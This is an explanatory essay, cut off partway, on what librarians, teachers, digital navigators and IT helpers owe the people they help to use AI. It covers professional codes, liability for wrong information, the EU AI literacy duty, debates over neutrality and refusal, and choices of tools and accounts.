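# Librarians, teachers and others who help the public use AI, and what they owe

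## Who helps the public use AI, and how

Many people first use artificial intelligence with someone else's help. A librarian shows a patron how to ask a chatbot a question, or a volunteer at a community centre helps a pensioner use one to write to the council. These helpers, whether paid or volunteer, did not build the tools and cannot change how they work, as a tool's provider (the company that runs it) can. But helpers often choose which tool a person tries first, and they influence how seriously that person takes the answers. They therefore bear some responsibility for what happens next, both to that person and to anyone else the result affects.

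### Four kinds of helper

Librarians get questions about AI at the reference desk, among many others. In *How Library Science Principles Power Community AI Literacy* (2026), Ruiz-Vazquez, an assistant manager at a branch library in Austin, Texas, describes retired residents who want to use a chatbot to understand dense municipal documents but don't know where to start. Other patrons bring in an email that appears to be from the tax authority and ask whether it is real or an AI-written fraud.

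A pupil might ask a teacher whether she may use a chatbot to outline an essay, and whether that counts as cheating. Teachers also use AI on their pupils' behalf, sometimes without being asked. One teacher told researchers in Maryland about using AI to get current information for students, so a whole class can receive AI output without using the tool themselves.

Digital navigators are community workers who teach people to use devices and the internet. In western Ohio they work with people who are unemployed or homeless, and at ten rural senior centres they show older adults how to pay bills and get health care online, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*. People might typically ask a navigator for help using AI to write a formal letter of complaint. Some navigators work in health care. *Designing Beyond Language*,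 a 2025 study of AI for patients with limited English, interviewed patient navigators who serve Spanish-speaking communities. It reports that they taught people to search for information with computers, the internet and AI, and that some of their clients had never used email.

IT helpers include help-desk staff, repair technicians and volunteers at computer clubs. Someone might bring a technician a new laptop with a preinstalled AI assistant and ask them to set up the assistant or remove it. A technician who sets it up chooses its settings, but may never see the questions the owner later types.

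Not all of these people like AI. The Library of Virginia, the state's library agency, surveyed 331 public library staff in August 2025. Only 11% were excited about AI in library work, while 28% were anxious and 16% indifferent. About a fifth felt a mix of all three.

### Four things they do

We can judge a helper's influence better from the task than from the job title. A librarian may do all four of the following tasks in one afternoon.

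The first way to help is to provide access by lending a device, opening an account, installing an app or recommending a tool. The helper chooses the tool and its initial settings, including privacy settings, but has almost no control afterwards, when the person can ask the tool anything at home.

A helper who advises a person during use can see the conversation as it happens. In this kind of assisted use, the person types and decides, while the helper can suggest a better question, point out a doubtful answer or advise against entering a bank account number. The helper can also refuse to go on, but cannot make the person take the advice.

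Proxy use, where the helper operates the tool on the person's behalf, leaves most decisions to the helper. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) reports discussions with mental-health workers and their clients about an imaginary case of this kind. Alex, a peer specialist, uses a chatbot during a conversation to find benefit programmes for Sam. The tool organises the information and recommends programmes for which Sam may be eligible. Alex would decide which of Sam's details to enter and which recommendations to pass on. Sam could still decide whether to apply, but might never see what the chatbot wrote, and so would have little chance of catching an error.

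Teaching reaches more people but gives the helper the least control over how each of them uses AI. A teacher or workshop leader chooses the examples and warnings, but can only hope that people remember them weeks later, when they are alone with a different question and perhaps a different tool.

The distinction helps with a disagreement among librarians. Brandy McNeil, president of the Public Library Association, told a town hall in January 2026 that library staff can support patrons in using AI without using it themselves (Information Today, *PLA Task Force Wrestles With the Upsides and Downsides of AI*, 2026). Ruiz-Vazquez argues that librarians who have not used the tools cannot teach them effectively. McNeil is right about some tasks, since someone who avoids AI can still explain a privacy policy or help a patron open an account. But Ruiz-Vazquez has the stronger argument when the task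 is running a workshop on how to question a chatbot.

### What a helper needs to know about the technology

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Older ones, such as those on customer-service pages, mostly followed fixed rules. Current ones run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of writing. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a study of how descriptions of AI shape people's view of it, gave its participants roughly this explanation.

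Developers first train such a model to predict the next word (strictly, the next "token", which may be part of a word) in many passages of text, adjusting it automatically whenever it predicts badly. They then train it on examples of good answers and use people's judgements to steer it towards helpful and safe responses. The finished model answers a question one token at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of the conversation so far. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

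*Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* used a comic strip to explain all this, comparing the result to "asking a very smart friend". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a friend who does not know the benefits office's opening hours will usually hesitate, while a model can give correct or invented hours with the same confidence. The process that makes its sentences read well does not check whether they are true. A statement or reference with no basis in fact is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which helps, but they can still misreport the pages they find. The Library of Virginia thinks outright falsehoods may be rarer than in the early days of chatbots, but its librarians report more and more requests for historical documents that do not exist.

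Providers also limit what their tools will do, through measures called safeguards. They may train a model to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to make a poison, or add a separate filter that blocks dangerous messages. Safeguards sometimes refuse harmless requests and let harmful ones through. They also do not ensure accuracy, so a chatbot may answer a question about pension rules without any refusal or warning and still get the rules wrong.

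An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as produce text. It may open websites, fill in forms, send messages or change files, often through the user's own accounts. Suppose a woman wants to apply for a housing benefit. A chatbot can draft the application, and she and her helper can read the draft before she sends it. An agent with access to her account might submit the application with a wrong income figure before either of them has read it. Agents can ask for approval before important steps, depending on the product and its settings. Many products work as both chatbot and agent, so a helper has to find out what a tool has permission to do, not just what it is called.

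### Earlier research on using technology through others

People relied on each other to use technology long before chatbots. In 2005 the communication scholar Maria Bakardjieva gave the name "warm expert" to someone who helps a novice with technology and is also personally close to them. The warm expert knows what the technology can do and what the novice needs from it, and connects the two. *Exploring heterogeneous ICT use among older adults* (Hänninen, Taipale and Luostari, 2020) contrasts warm experts with "cold experts", the professionals, whom novices typically liked less because the professionals did not know them as well.

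Hänninen and colleagues found that the need for help does not fade as devices get easier and more people grow up with them. They had 22 Finnish university students observe and interview 111 members of their own families in 2014 and 2015, and concentrated on relatives aged 75 and over. Some of the grandparents were fluent users, some needed regular help and some wanted nothing to do with digital technology. Others had used it happily for years until poor health made it difficult. The researchers argue that people continue to need help because simpler-looking devices hide more functions and more connections between services. Their material is limited in that it mainly reflects the grandchildren's view, but the argument applies easily to AI, because a chat window looks simpler than almost any earlier software and gives few clues to what lies behind it.

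Korpela, Pajula and Hänninen note in *Older Adults Learning Digital Skills Together* (2023) that older adults get most of their digital support from family and friends, and that people without such contacts risk going without. Librarians and navigators fill part of that gap. By Bakardjieva's definition they are cold experts, even when they are friendly, and they have to learn in twenty minutes what a relative would already know about the person.

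A second line of research looks at what the go-between actually does. Sambasivan, Cutrell and colleagues (2010), in *Intermediated technology use in developing communities*, studied two slums in Bangalore, India, where people who could not read, operate or afford a device benefited from it through others. They identified three patterns:

- In proximate enabling, the skilled user enters what the other person wants into the device.
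- In proximate translation, the skilled user interprets what the device shows.
- In surrogate usage, the skilled user does both.

Surrogate usage is close to what proxy use means for AI. The terms are not entirely settled, since *Social media by proxy*, a study of older adults, uses "proxy" both for doing the whole task and for looser kinds of help. The Bangalore scheme is useful because it separates help with the question from help with the answer, and AI makes both harder. A helper who interprets a chatbot's answer has to explain it and judge whether it is true, whereas a neighbour who reads out a text message only has to read it correctly.

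Newer work shows that the effects can reach people other than the two at the screen. In *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, participants sometimes took a worry about a relative to an AI tool, interpreted the response and acted on it at home. A child could be affected by a parent's chatbot conversation without knowing about it. Help can also go both ways. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on families, includes a study in which younger members introduced AI tools and fixed problems while older members supplied judgement and context. Similarly, a helper who knows the software may well know less than the client about the client's landlord, illness or former employer.

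### How many people ask

Most of the audience polled at the Public Library Association's town hall said that patrons had asked their staff about AI, Information Today reported. Most also said that their library had no AI policy. The Library of Virginia also describes users who come in with questions, often worried ones, about AI's safety, ethics and environmental effects.

Good Things Foundation, a British digital-inclusion charity, brought together libraries, councils, housing providers, health bodies and community organisations in Manchester and London in May and June 2026. Its *Regional meet-up* (2026) reports that people rarely ask about AI unprompted and need a gentle introduction first. Their interest grows when AI can help with a specific task, such as writing a letter to the council, translating for a newly arrived refugee, or planning cheap meals from a photograph of the fridge.

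Both accounts can be true. The American poll asked whether patrons had raised the subject at all, so a library with one question in a year would count as a yes, and librarians who attend an event about AI may be unusually alert to it. The British groups were describing how often the subject comes up among people whom digital services already leave out. Neither source gives a count of enquiries. People who don't ask may still need help. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian-speaking adults, found that half of users had received no AI training, and that even active users rated their own knowledge as low. People who use a chatbot every day may see no reason to ask a librarian about it, and people who have never tried one may not know what to ask.

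### The money for digital navigators

In the United States, the supply of helpers has depended partly on a court case. Congress passed the Digital Equity Act in 2021 with $2.75 billion for internet access and skills. Du and Turner Lee's *Why AI readiness requires digital literacy and inclusion* (2025) lists $60 million for state plans, $1.44 billion for carrying them out and $1.25 billion for competitive grants to community groups and coalitions. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit, won $25.7 million of the competitive money in January 2025 for cheap or free devices and a group of digital navigators, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Trump*.

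In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the programme, calling it unconstitutional because the law allowed grants to take account of race. The Alliance sued that October. By the following spring its affiliates had scrapped projects and some organisations had closed, as Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After Cancellation, Digital Equity Act Tied Up in Legal Challenges* (2026) reported.

In July 2026, Judge John Bates agreed that the racial criterion was unconstitutional but held that the rest of the competitive programme could stand without it, and the government promised to restore the programme. In October the government told the court that it was on track to open a new funding round in December, as Neenan reports in *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round* (2026). That does not put the navigators back at work. KFF Health News reports that the Alliance must apply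 again and that the Ohio organisation that expected a share of its grant has been looking for other money. The $1.44 billion for states is in a worse position because the government never distributed it, and Treschitta and Bergson-Shilcock, in *Federal Digital Equity Funding is Restored, But Changes are in Store*, think it is unclear whether the ruling helps the states at all.

Du and Turner Lee point out that the same administration made AI literacy a priority while it withdrew this money. They argue that a person who cannot use a computer or phone will get little from a lesson about AI. Talking to a chatbot by voice may lower that barrier somewhat, but people still need a device and a connection.

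### Whether AI is replacing human help

People may turn to chatbots for help using AI. Kim, Sim and colleagues (2026) state in *AI-Enabled Digital Literacy Support* that AI tools are "gradually replacing" the technology help that libraries, schools and community centres offer. Their study is the most direct evidence on this question, but it does not measure whether AI tools are replacing that help.

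The researchers interviewed 22 Maryland residents over Zoom in December 2024. All had used digital support from people, and all turned out to have used AI for similar purposes. They generally preferred the AI because it answered at once, at any hour, and they could repeat a question without feeling they were bothering someone. Two found that it handled their language better than English-speaking staff did. One went to libraries first and turned to ChatGPT when the staff could not help.

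The interviewees trusted the tools almost completely. One put their trust at 99%. Another believed that the information was "tested and certified", and a third believed that the tool would indicate when it could not answer, which a chatbot does not do when it fabricates an answer. Few mentioned privacy, and those who did still trusted the tools.

Twenty of the 22 interviewees were men, all were between 25 and 44, and 17 had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not typical clients of a senior centre. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that older or less educated people might respond differently. On average, the interviewees still used human help several times a month and rated their intention to continue at 4.55 out of 5. Many had started using AI because support staff introduced them to it. The misplaced trust developed in people who had been in regular contact with human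 helpers.

Clearer signs of substitution come from narrower tasks. Virginia Beach's public library introduced a chatbot in 2025 to answer questions about opening hours, locations and services. The Library of Virginia relays a figure of more than 110,000 engagements a month and reports that the chatbot frees staff for more involved questions, but the figure counts uses of the chatbot, not enquiries that would otherwise have reached the desk. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), an interview study of 19 blind and low-vision people, found that AI tools were beginning to replace requests to other people, such as asking a relative to read a label. For someone who has always had to ask, no longer needing to is a gain in independence if the tool reads the label correctly.

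## What helpers owe, and why

Support staff introduced many of Kim and colleagues' interviewees to AI, and most people would probably agree that the staff owed them a warning about trusting it too far. How much a helper owes, and to whom, depends on the reasons for that duty. A volunteer who helps one afternoon a month does not owe a visitor everything that a teacher owes a class of thirteen-year-olds.

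### What creates a duty

Suppose the benefits office has turned down a woman's claim, and she asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal. A volunteer sitting beside her says the answer looks right, so she does not ring the office. If the answer is wrong, she is worse off than if she had come alone and stayed doubtful. She relied on his remark when she would otherwise have checked, and that is enough to give him a duty to be careful, even though he is unpaid. The duty would be weaker if he had told her plainly that he did not know the rule.

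People rely on some helpers more than others. R. David Lankes, a library scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, has noticed that students have learned to doubt an answer from AI but tend to believe one from the library, according to Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible. A librarian who repeats a chatbot's answer may therefore lead students to trust it more than they should. Pupils depend even more on a teacher, because the teacher marks their work and they cannot choose another.

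The duty is stronger when the helper knows more than the person being helped. Someone who has never heard that chatbots invent references won't know to ask whether this one has, so the helper has to raise the subject. The volunteer may know little more than the visitor and so have less to tell her, but he still owes her honesty about how little he knows. A salaried librarian has less excuse for not knowing, because keeping up with information tools is part of her job. A teacher's advantage is often in judging a chatbot's advice rather than in using the software. A thirteen-year-old may be quicker with a chatbot than his teacher but much worse at recognising that its advice about dieting is dangerous.

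Helpers are responsible only for what they can affect, and they control far more in proxy use, when they operate the AI for someone, than in teaching. During a session, a volunteer who types for a visitor can owe that visitor more care than a librarian owes the people who pick up her leaflet. Teachers have a different kind of control, because a pupil whose homework requires a chatbot cannot easily refuse, while a library visitor can leave. The teacher therefore has to supply some of the caution that an adult would exercise for herself.

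Some duties exist only because a helper accepted them. If the volunteer offers to check the appeal date and ring the woman tomorrow, he owes her a phone call that she could not have demanded before he offered. Librarians and teachers make broader promises when they take a job that comes with a code of conduct, and even people who have never read the code can expect them to keep those promises. A volunteer has usually agreed to less, but he is still bound by what he agreed to.

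Helping a client use AI can put other people at risk. A complaint letter might contain an invented accusation against a landlord, or a pupil might want to alter a classmate's photograph. The client's willingness to take the risk cannot settle such cases, because the risk falls on someone else. Concern for third parties can also conflict with loyalty to the client, whose confidence the helper would normally keep. Many places require teachers to report signs that a child is in danger, but often don't require the same of volunteers.

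Being paid has a limited effect on what a helper owes, because visitors often cannot tell whether a helper is paid and rely on the help either way. A salary mainly affects what the public can expect a helper to know and to have promised.

### Professional codes, laws and contracts

The American Library Association (ALA) adopted its first code of ethics in 1939. The version in the ALA's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies* commits librarians to giving accurate, unbiased and courteous answers, keeping what people ask and read confidential, and maintaining their own knowledge. Librarians must also keep their personal convictions from interfering with access to information. The preamble bases their responsibility partly on the fact that they "significantly influence or control" how information reaches people. In 2021, the ALA's governing Council unanimously added a ninth principle,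 on racial and social justice (ALA, *ALA adopts new Code of Ethics principle on racial and social justice*, 2021).

The American Library Association (ALA) does not enforce this code. Its ethics committee explains that the ALA does not license librarians, so it could only expel or censure a member, and that it lacks the resources to hold fair hearings. The committee encourages each library to adopt the code as local policy, which leaves enforcement to the employer. So how firmly a librarian is held to her promise to the public depends a good deal on where she works.

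In June 2026, the American Library Association's Council approved more specific advice, the *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions (American Libraries, *Council II*, 2026). A 30-member working group developed the guidance, and the ALA intends to keep revising it (American Library Association, *ALA Council adopts Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, 2026).

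Most of the guidance concerns institutions. Libraries should use AI only for a documented public purpose, after reviewing its risks and how its vendor handles data. Staff remain accountable for automated decisions and should have the authority to overrule a recommendation that looks wrong. Patrons should be able to get help from a person with any service that AI affects. During the debate, Council members asked for more on copyright and more input from school librarians, so the advice may be least complete for librarians who work with children.

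Courts enforce teachers' duty of care. An English court held in 1893 that a schoolmaster must take as much care of his boys as a careful father would, and courts in English-speaking countries still expect teachers to take reasonable care to prevent harm they could foresee. Courts apply this duty far more readily to injury than to bad teaching. In 1976 a California appeal court rejected a claim by a young man who had left high school barely able to read, partly because the judges saw no workable standard for good teaching. So an American teacher who leaves a class unsupervised with a chatbot that encourages self-harm probably runs a greater legal risk than one who repeats a chatbot's mistake about the French Revolution.

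American health insurance has stricter rules for helpers who are meant to be impartial. Under the Affordable Care Act, organisations called navigators (separate from digital navigators) help people choose a plan on an insurance exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) bars insurers from acting as navigators and bars navigators from taking any payment, direct or indirect, from an insurer for enrolling people. Navigators must maintain their expertise and give information in a "fair, accurate and impartial manner". CMS, the federal agency that oversees them, applies the conflict-of-interest rules even to an employee who only helps to oversee the programme's marketing. CMS explains that ties to an insurer could affect, or appear to affect, the help people get, and could lead a navigator to steer them towards a certain plan.

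No equivalent rule seems to cover a digital navigator whose employer accepts money, free subscriptions or training materials from an AI provider. The ALA code forbids librarians to advance private interests at users' expense, but the insurance rule is stronger because it removes the interest altogether, so helpers don't have to resist it. Applying the insurance rule in full could be hard on community groups that have just lost federal grants, since a provider's free course may be the only one they can get. These groups could at least disclose who paid for the workshop.

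An IT helper's duties usually come from a contract. A repair shop owes the customer the job it agreed to do, and in Britain the Consumer Rights Act 2015 also requires reasonable care and skill. Employment terms and data protection law typically stop a technician from passing on what he sees on a customer's machine, which may now include months of saved chatbot conversations. These duties are enforceable but narrow. A technician paid to replace a battery doesn't owe the customer a lesson about her laptop's AI assistant. But if he notices that the assistant can read all her email, he should tell her, because this is important and she probably doesn't know it. A volunteer at a computer club may see the same files without having a contract.

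### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required institutions that provide or deploy AI systems to ensure that their staff, including helpers, had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Institutions must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

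The AI Act defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A public library whose staff draft answers with a chatbot is therefore a deployer. The duty appears to cover its volunteers too, if they use AI on the library's behalf. The library has to consider what these people already know, the setting in which they will use AI, and the people on whom they will use it. A man who helps his neighbour at her home has no such duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies when patrons use their own chatbot accounts on a library computer, because the library may not be using the AI system.

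Article 4 does not require institutions to teach the public. The EU softened the article's requirements mainly to spare smaller organisations, and the European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. A library that does nothing has broken the rule, but one that gives its volunteers a sensible short course has probably done enough, even if one of them learns nothing from it.

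### Liability for wrong information

A person who sues over careless advice generally has to show that the helper owed her a legal duty of care and gave the information carelessly, and that she suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Librarians have rarely had to defend such a claim. *Chicken Little at the Reference Desk* (Healey, 1995) found no reported court decisions and no established legal theory that would make them liable. *The sky may yet fall on firm librarians* (Mackler and Saint-Onge, 1996) replied that librarians employed by law firms might face liability.

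The Florida Department of State's *Libraries as information providers* notes that in 2008 Healey still knew of no librarian or other information professional who had been successfully sued for giving users incorrect information. That was long before today's chatbots, and court records also leave out threats and private settlements. Library Journal's *Publishing Ethics and Platform Neutrality* similarly points out that when someone threatens to sue librarians over what they publish, a threat that works may never become public.

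The Florida department attributes the low risk partly to the librarian's traditional role. Librarians have acted as consultants, unlike doctors and lawyers, who accept a client's trust and can therefore owe loyalty and full disclosure. But Florida's courts recognise an "undertaker's doctrine", under which someone who undertakes a task owes a duty that grows with their involvement and the risk. Libraries that help people complete government forms have become more involved and taken on more risk, and the department thinks it is time to reassess.

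AI could involve helpers more deeply in people's affairs. A librarian who shows the woman where to type her question about the appeal does little more than point to a shelf. If he assures her that the date is right, a court might find that he has given advice as well as information, and owes her a greater duty. If he runs an agent that files the appeal for her, he is even more involved, and an error does more damage.

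In practice the woman would probably sue the helper's employer, which is usually legally responsible for its employees' carelessness at work and has more money than the helper. In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects volunteers for non-profits and public bodies from many claims of ordinary negligence, but it does not protect the organisations. Some public bodies have their own immunities.

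An institution that puts its own chatbot on its website is more exposed to legal claims. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was under a thousand Canadian dollars and the decision does not bind other courts, but a library would probably do no better with the same argument. No librarian, teacher or digital navigator appears to have lost a case for passing on an answer from somebody else's chatbot.

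Disclaimers give helpers some protection. In 1963 Britain's highest court accepted that careless advice can create liability when someone reasonably relies on it, but the bank in that case was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility. A writer in Information Today in 2000 compared a good disclaimer to a patient's informed consent, because the searcher explains what she will do and what can go wrong. This is a better model than small print because a person who understands the explanation will also rely less on a doubtful answer.

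Fear of lawsuits may do more harm than the lawsuits. The Florida department reports that some library managers told staff to find the government forms people asked for but not to help interpret or complete them. This protected the library but left people who could not understand the forms without help from staff.

### Neutral service

Librarians can agree on all this and still disagree about what attitude to take to AI. *Getting Started with AI*, a guide for library staff from the Public Library Association, a division of the American Library Association, recommends that libraries stay neutral about products, neither promoting nor discouraging specific tools, and help people understand them and ask good questions.

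Neutrality protects patrons from the opinions of whoever is at the desk. Staff in the Library of Virginia's survey ranged from excited to anxious about AI, and without a neutrality rule, they might urge one patron to use it and warn another with the same question against it. A public library also serves taxpayers who disagree about AI, and a librarian who recommends one brand is giving it free advertising.

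Under the guide, a neutral helper can still warn people. It expects all staff to know that chatbots make errors and fabricate, to understand what the tools do with personal information, and to discuss which uses call for care, such as sensitive or high-stakes decisions. Telling the woman that a chatbot may have got her appeal deadline wrong favours no company. Insurance navigators must also be impartial, but under the Code of Federal Regulations a state may not stop them from advising people on the comparative benefits of different plans.

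Staying neutral is harder when the facts favour one product. If one chatbot lets people keep their conversations out of its training data and another does not, an honest comparison will put some people off the second. A navigator would make the comparison and leave the choice to the client, and a librarian can do the same. Taken literally, however, a rule against discouraging any particular product would also stop staff from warning people about a fake ChatGPT app that steals passwords, which the association cannot have intended. Staff can compare tools impartially without pretending that the tools are equally good. Even the guide's list of the most widely used tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek) directs attention to five companies.

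### Harm reduction

The American Library Association's AI guidance recommends teaching people about AI through a "harm-reduction lens", an idea from public health. Needle exchanges, for example, give drug users clean needles without approving of drug use or waiting for them to stop. For AI, the association recommends starting from what patrons already know, helping them recognise risks and supporting safer choices. Staff should avoid shaming anyone, whether they are curious about AI, already use it, have to use it, distrust it or want to avoid it.

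Advice on using AI more safely works well for people who have little choice about using it. A warehouse worker whose employer arranges shifts through an AI assistant gains nothing from being told to boycott it, but he might benefit from knowing what not to tell it. Shame can also discourage people from telling helpers how they use AI. A pupil who expects a telling-off is unlikely to mention that she has been asking a chatbot about her depression.

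People who like AI may resent the comparison with drugs, since using a chatbot to plan dinner does very little harm. The guidance partly answers this objection by saying staff should also teach AI's benefits. A more serious problem is that needle exchanges mainly protect drug users and those close to them, whereas AI can help someone hurt a stranger. Nobody should help a fraudster use AI more safely, and for such cases the guidance has a separate principle against using AI to harm others. Helpers need this principle as well as harm reduction. It is also unclear whether harm reduction works with AI, since the success of needle exchanges is weak evidence about chatbots and the guidance cites no trial of the approach.

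The ALA also tries to accommodate librarians who want to avoid AI entirely. It calls a considered decision to delay, omit or remove a product "an affirmative professional choice", but it also holds that libraries must provide an environment where people can access AI. These positions are compatible if a library can decline to buy an AI search tool and still let patrons use a chatbot on its computers and ask staff about it, but not if declining AI means turning those patrons away.

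### Engagement as a duty

Michael Hanegan, founder of the Center for the Future of Learning and Work, thinks librarians have a duty to engage with AI. "Disengagement from AI guarantees your vulnerability," he told a panel at the ALA's 2026 conference (American Libraries, *Exercising Agency with AI*, 2026). He said his mother often falls for deepfakes. She grew up trusting video and does not know what AI can now produce. He had heard that some librarians were thinking of ignoring AI, and he asked what institution would then help her and her friends.

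His argument does not depend on whether AI is good. A woman who never opens a chatbot can still receive a fake video of her grandson asking for money. She cannot protect herself from something she has not heard of, and the library may be the only place nearby where she could learn about it for free. If librarians know about such videos and say nothing, they leave her exposed. The argument rests mainly on this gap in knowledge, which is a strong reason to at least tell people what AI can do.

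"Guarantees" is too strong, since many people learn about deepfakes from the news or their children. Hanegan's example also doesn't show that a library has to use AI. McNeil, the Public Library Association's president, said on the same panel that the point was to give patrons agency, whether or not a library adopts the technology. Librarians at the New York Public Library, where McNeil works, have taught people about the dangers of letting AI write their CVs and cover letters without checking the results.

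Lankes questions whether more teaching will help. Friedman reports his suggestion that AI literacy may be reaching a psychological limit, because people cannot question everything they see and hear. He thinks they may need relief from constant vigilance more than further instruction. If he is right, Hanegan's mother might benefit more from one simple habit than from a course on spotting deepfakes. A branch with one member of staff could, for example, teach her in five minutes to ring her grandson on his usual number before sending money.

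### Principled refusal

Some librarians think the profession should resist AI. The Library Freedom Project, a network that trains library workers in privacy and technology, makes this case. In *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*, a presentation for the project, Wilson (2026) objects that companies train AI on people's data without their consent, pay workers in poorer countries low wages to label it, and use enormous amounts of energy with little public oversight. She also criticises companies for adding AI features to existing products with few ways to turn them off. She argues that opting out is a legitimate response, and that people who call AI inevitable are trying to settle a question that remains open.

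Librarians have professional reasons too. In a 2025 discussion in C&RL News, one librarian pointed out that the United States has lost nearly 80,000 librarian positions since 2006, while the profession adopted one fashionable technology after another in the hope of staying relevant. This casts doubt on the idea that learning to use AI will save librarians' jobs, though it doesn't show that the enthusiasm for technology caused the losses.

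Lankes held focus groups with librarians who wanted no AI in libraries, and found that they could explain how language models work and why they considered them unreliable, so ignorance does not explain their resistance. They had concluded that adopting AI would send the wrong signal about what a library is. In a Book Industry Study Group survey that Friedman describes, about 34% of library respondents were ethically opposed to AI. About a third did not use it and had no plans to, compared with 20% of all respondents across publishing. The library respondents were mostly experienced and tended to work for large institutions, so the figures may not hold for librarians in general.

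The Library Freedom Project's own survey cannot show how common such views are. Over three weeks in the autumn of 2025, 555 library workers responded, and their answers were overwhelmingly negative. But the project said in its invitation, reposted as *LFP - AI in Libraries Survey* (2025), that the survey reflected its sceptical approach and focused mostly on potential harms, so people who like AI had little reason to fill it in.

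The refusers know how the technology works, but their technical criticisms can go out of date quickly. In slides from May 2026, Wilson still describes ChatGPT as running on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and asks when AI last really worked, which is an odd question when many people use these tools successfully every day. The refusers' objections about consent, wages and energy are stronger because they do not depend on how well the tools work.

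Whether refusal abandons the people most at risk depends on what the librarian refuses to do. She can decline to use AI herself, or argue against buying it, and still warn Hanegan's mother about deepfakes. The Library Freedom Project (2026) offers librarians guides that show people how to remove AI from their searches and avoid it in everyday devices, which helps anyone who wants to opt out. Wilson describes the project as combining long-term organising with "short-term harm reduction", so even its approach does not require sending people away. Lankes does not conclude from his focus groups that librarians should send people away either. In the UT Austin School of Information's *The Humans in the Loop*, he sees librarians as intermediaries who help the public understand when AI is useful and when to trust it.

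The hard cases involve people who need AI or have to use it. A blind man may want help setting up an app that reads his post to him, and a jobseeker may face an application form that only works through a chatbot. If a librarian refuses to help them, they go home without what they came for, and the company behind the tool barely notices. The librarian could argue that refusals add to public pressure, and that nobody should have to act against her conscience. Both points have some force, but neither is a good reason for the blind man to go without help. In a large library, she could refer him to a colleague, as doctors with conscientious objections often do with patients. In a branch where she works alone, she should help him and take up her objections with the people who make and buy such tools.

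## Choosing tools, accounts and written rules

A helper usually works with a tool someone else chose, on a computer someone else set up. Before a patron sits down, the library or school has settled whether to offer AI, which tool to offer, whose account people use, what the computer keeps, what staff may type in, and what happens to someone who wants to avoid AI. Many institutions have settled these things by default, without writing them down.

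### Whether to offer AI at all

The first test is the American Library Association's, which asks whether a tool serves a documented public purpose. Helping residents understand letters from the council would meet that test, but keeping up with a neighbouring library would not. The association also allows a trial or limited use, which suits a library that is unsure.

The US Department of Education gave schools a similar starting point in August 2026, in non-binding guidance on classroom technology. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) lists the guidance's five questions: what learning problem the tool solves, when to use it, who should use it, for how long, and what evidence shows that it improves learning. The evidence question is the hardest to answer for AI, because a provider may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

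A library that buys no AI tools still needs a rule about using chatbots on its public computers, and it needs to tell staff whether they may help patrons with them. Unless the library blocks the websites, patrons can open a chatbot in any browser and ask a librarian what to type.

Small libraries have the least capacity to choose AI tools and write rules for them. OCLC's *What 698 Library Leaders Are Telling Us About AI* (2026), a survey of American library directors by a library-services cooperative, found that 67% of directors at large research libraries used AI every day. Among directors of small public libraries, 14% used it every day and 26% did not use it at all. A director who has never used a chatbot will find it hard to review one, and may do better to borrow a larger library's review than to write her own.

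### Which tool

The American Library Association gives libraries a list of things to find out from a vendor. Put as questions, they are roughly these:

- Are the AI features on by default, and can the library turn them off?
- What data does the system collect, and does it log prompts, searches, account activity, reference enquiries or what staff type?
- Does the vendor use the data to train models or improve its products?
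- Where does the vendor keep the data, for how long, and which subcontractors handle it?
- How can the library get the data deleted, and what rights does it have to audit the vendor or leave?

If a library cannot find out how a system handles data, the association advises it to delay, limit, refuse or stop that use.

These questions suit a vendor who wants the library's business, but a branch librarian cannot expect the maker of a free chatbot to answer them. She has to look on the provider's help pages, where she will probably learn whether the provider trains on conversations, but she will have no right to audit anything. Applied strictly, the association's advice could rule out free chatbots, although the association also wants patrons to have access to AI. It makes more sense to apply the strict test to tools that the library buys or that staff use for library work. When patrons choose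 a public chatbot, staff can tell them what they learned from the help pages.

A review can also go out of date when a vendor adds AI to a product the library already has. Seattle Public Library's July 2025 policy, *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence*, addresses this by requiring a committee's approval for AI components within approved software and for free tools. The committee can ask the vendor to complete a standard factsheet, or it can consult one already on file in a shared registry. Using an existing factsheet saves work, and a small library could do the same.

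### Whose account

People can use a chatbot with their own account, with a shared library login or, for some tools, without logging in.

A shared login is the quickest option to set up, but it is the worst choice. The next person can read what the last one typed, which might include a diagnosis or a bank balance. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also bar users from making an account available to anyone else and hold the account's owner responsible for what happens in it. The provider cannot tell the users apart either, which matters if one of them misuses the tool.

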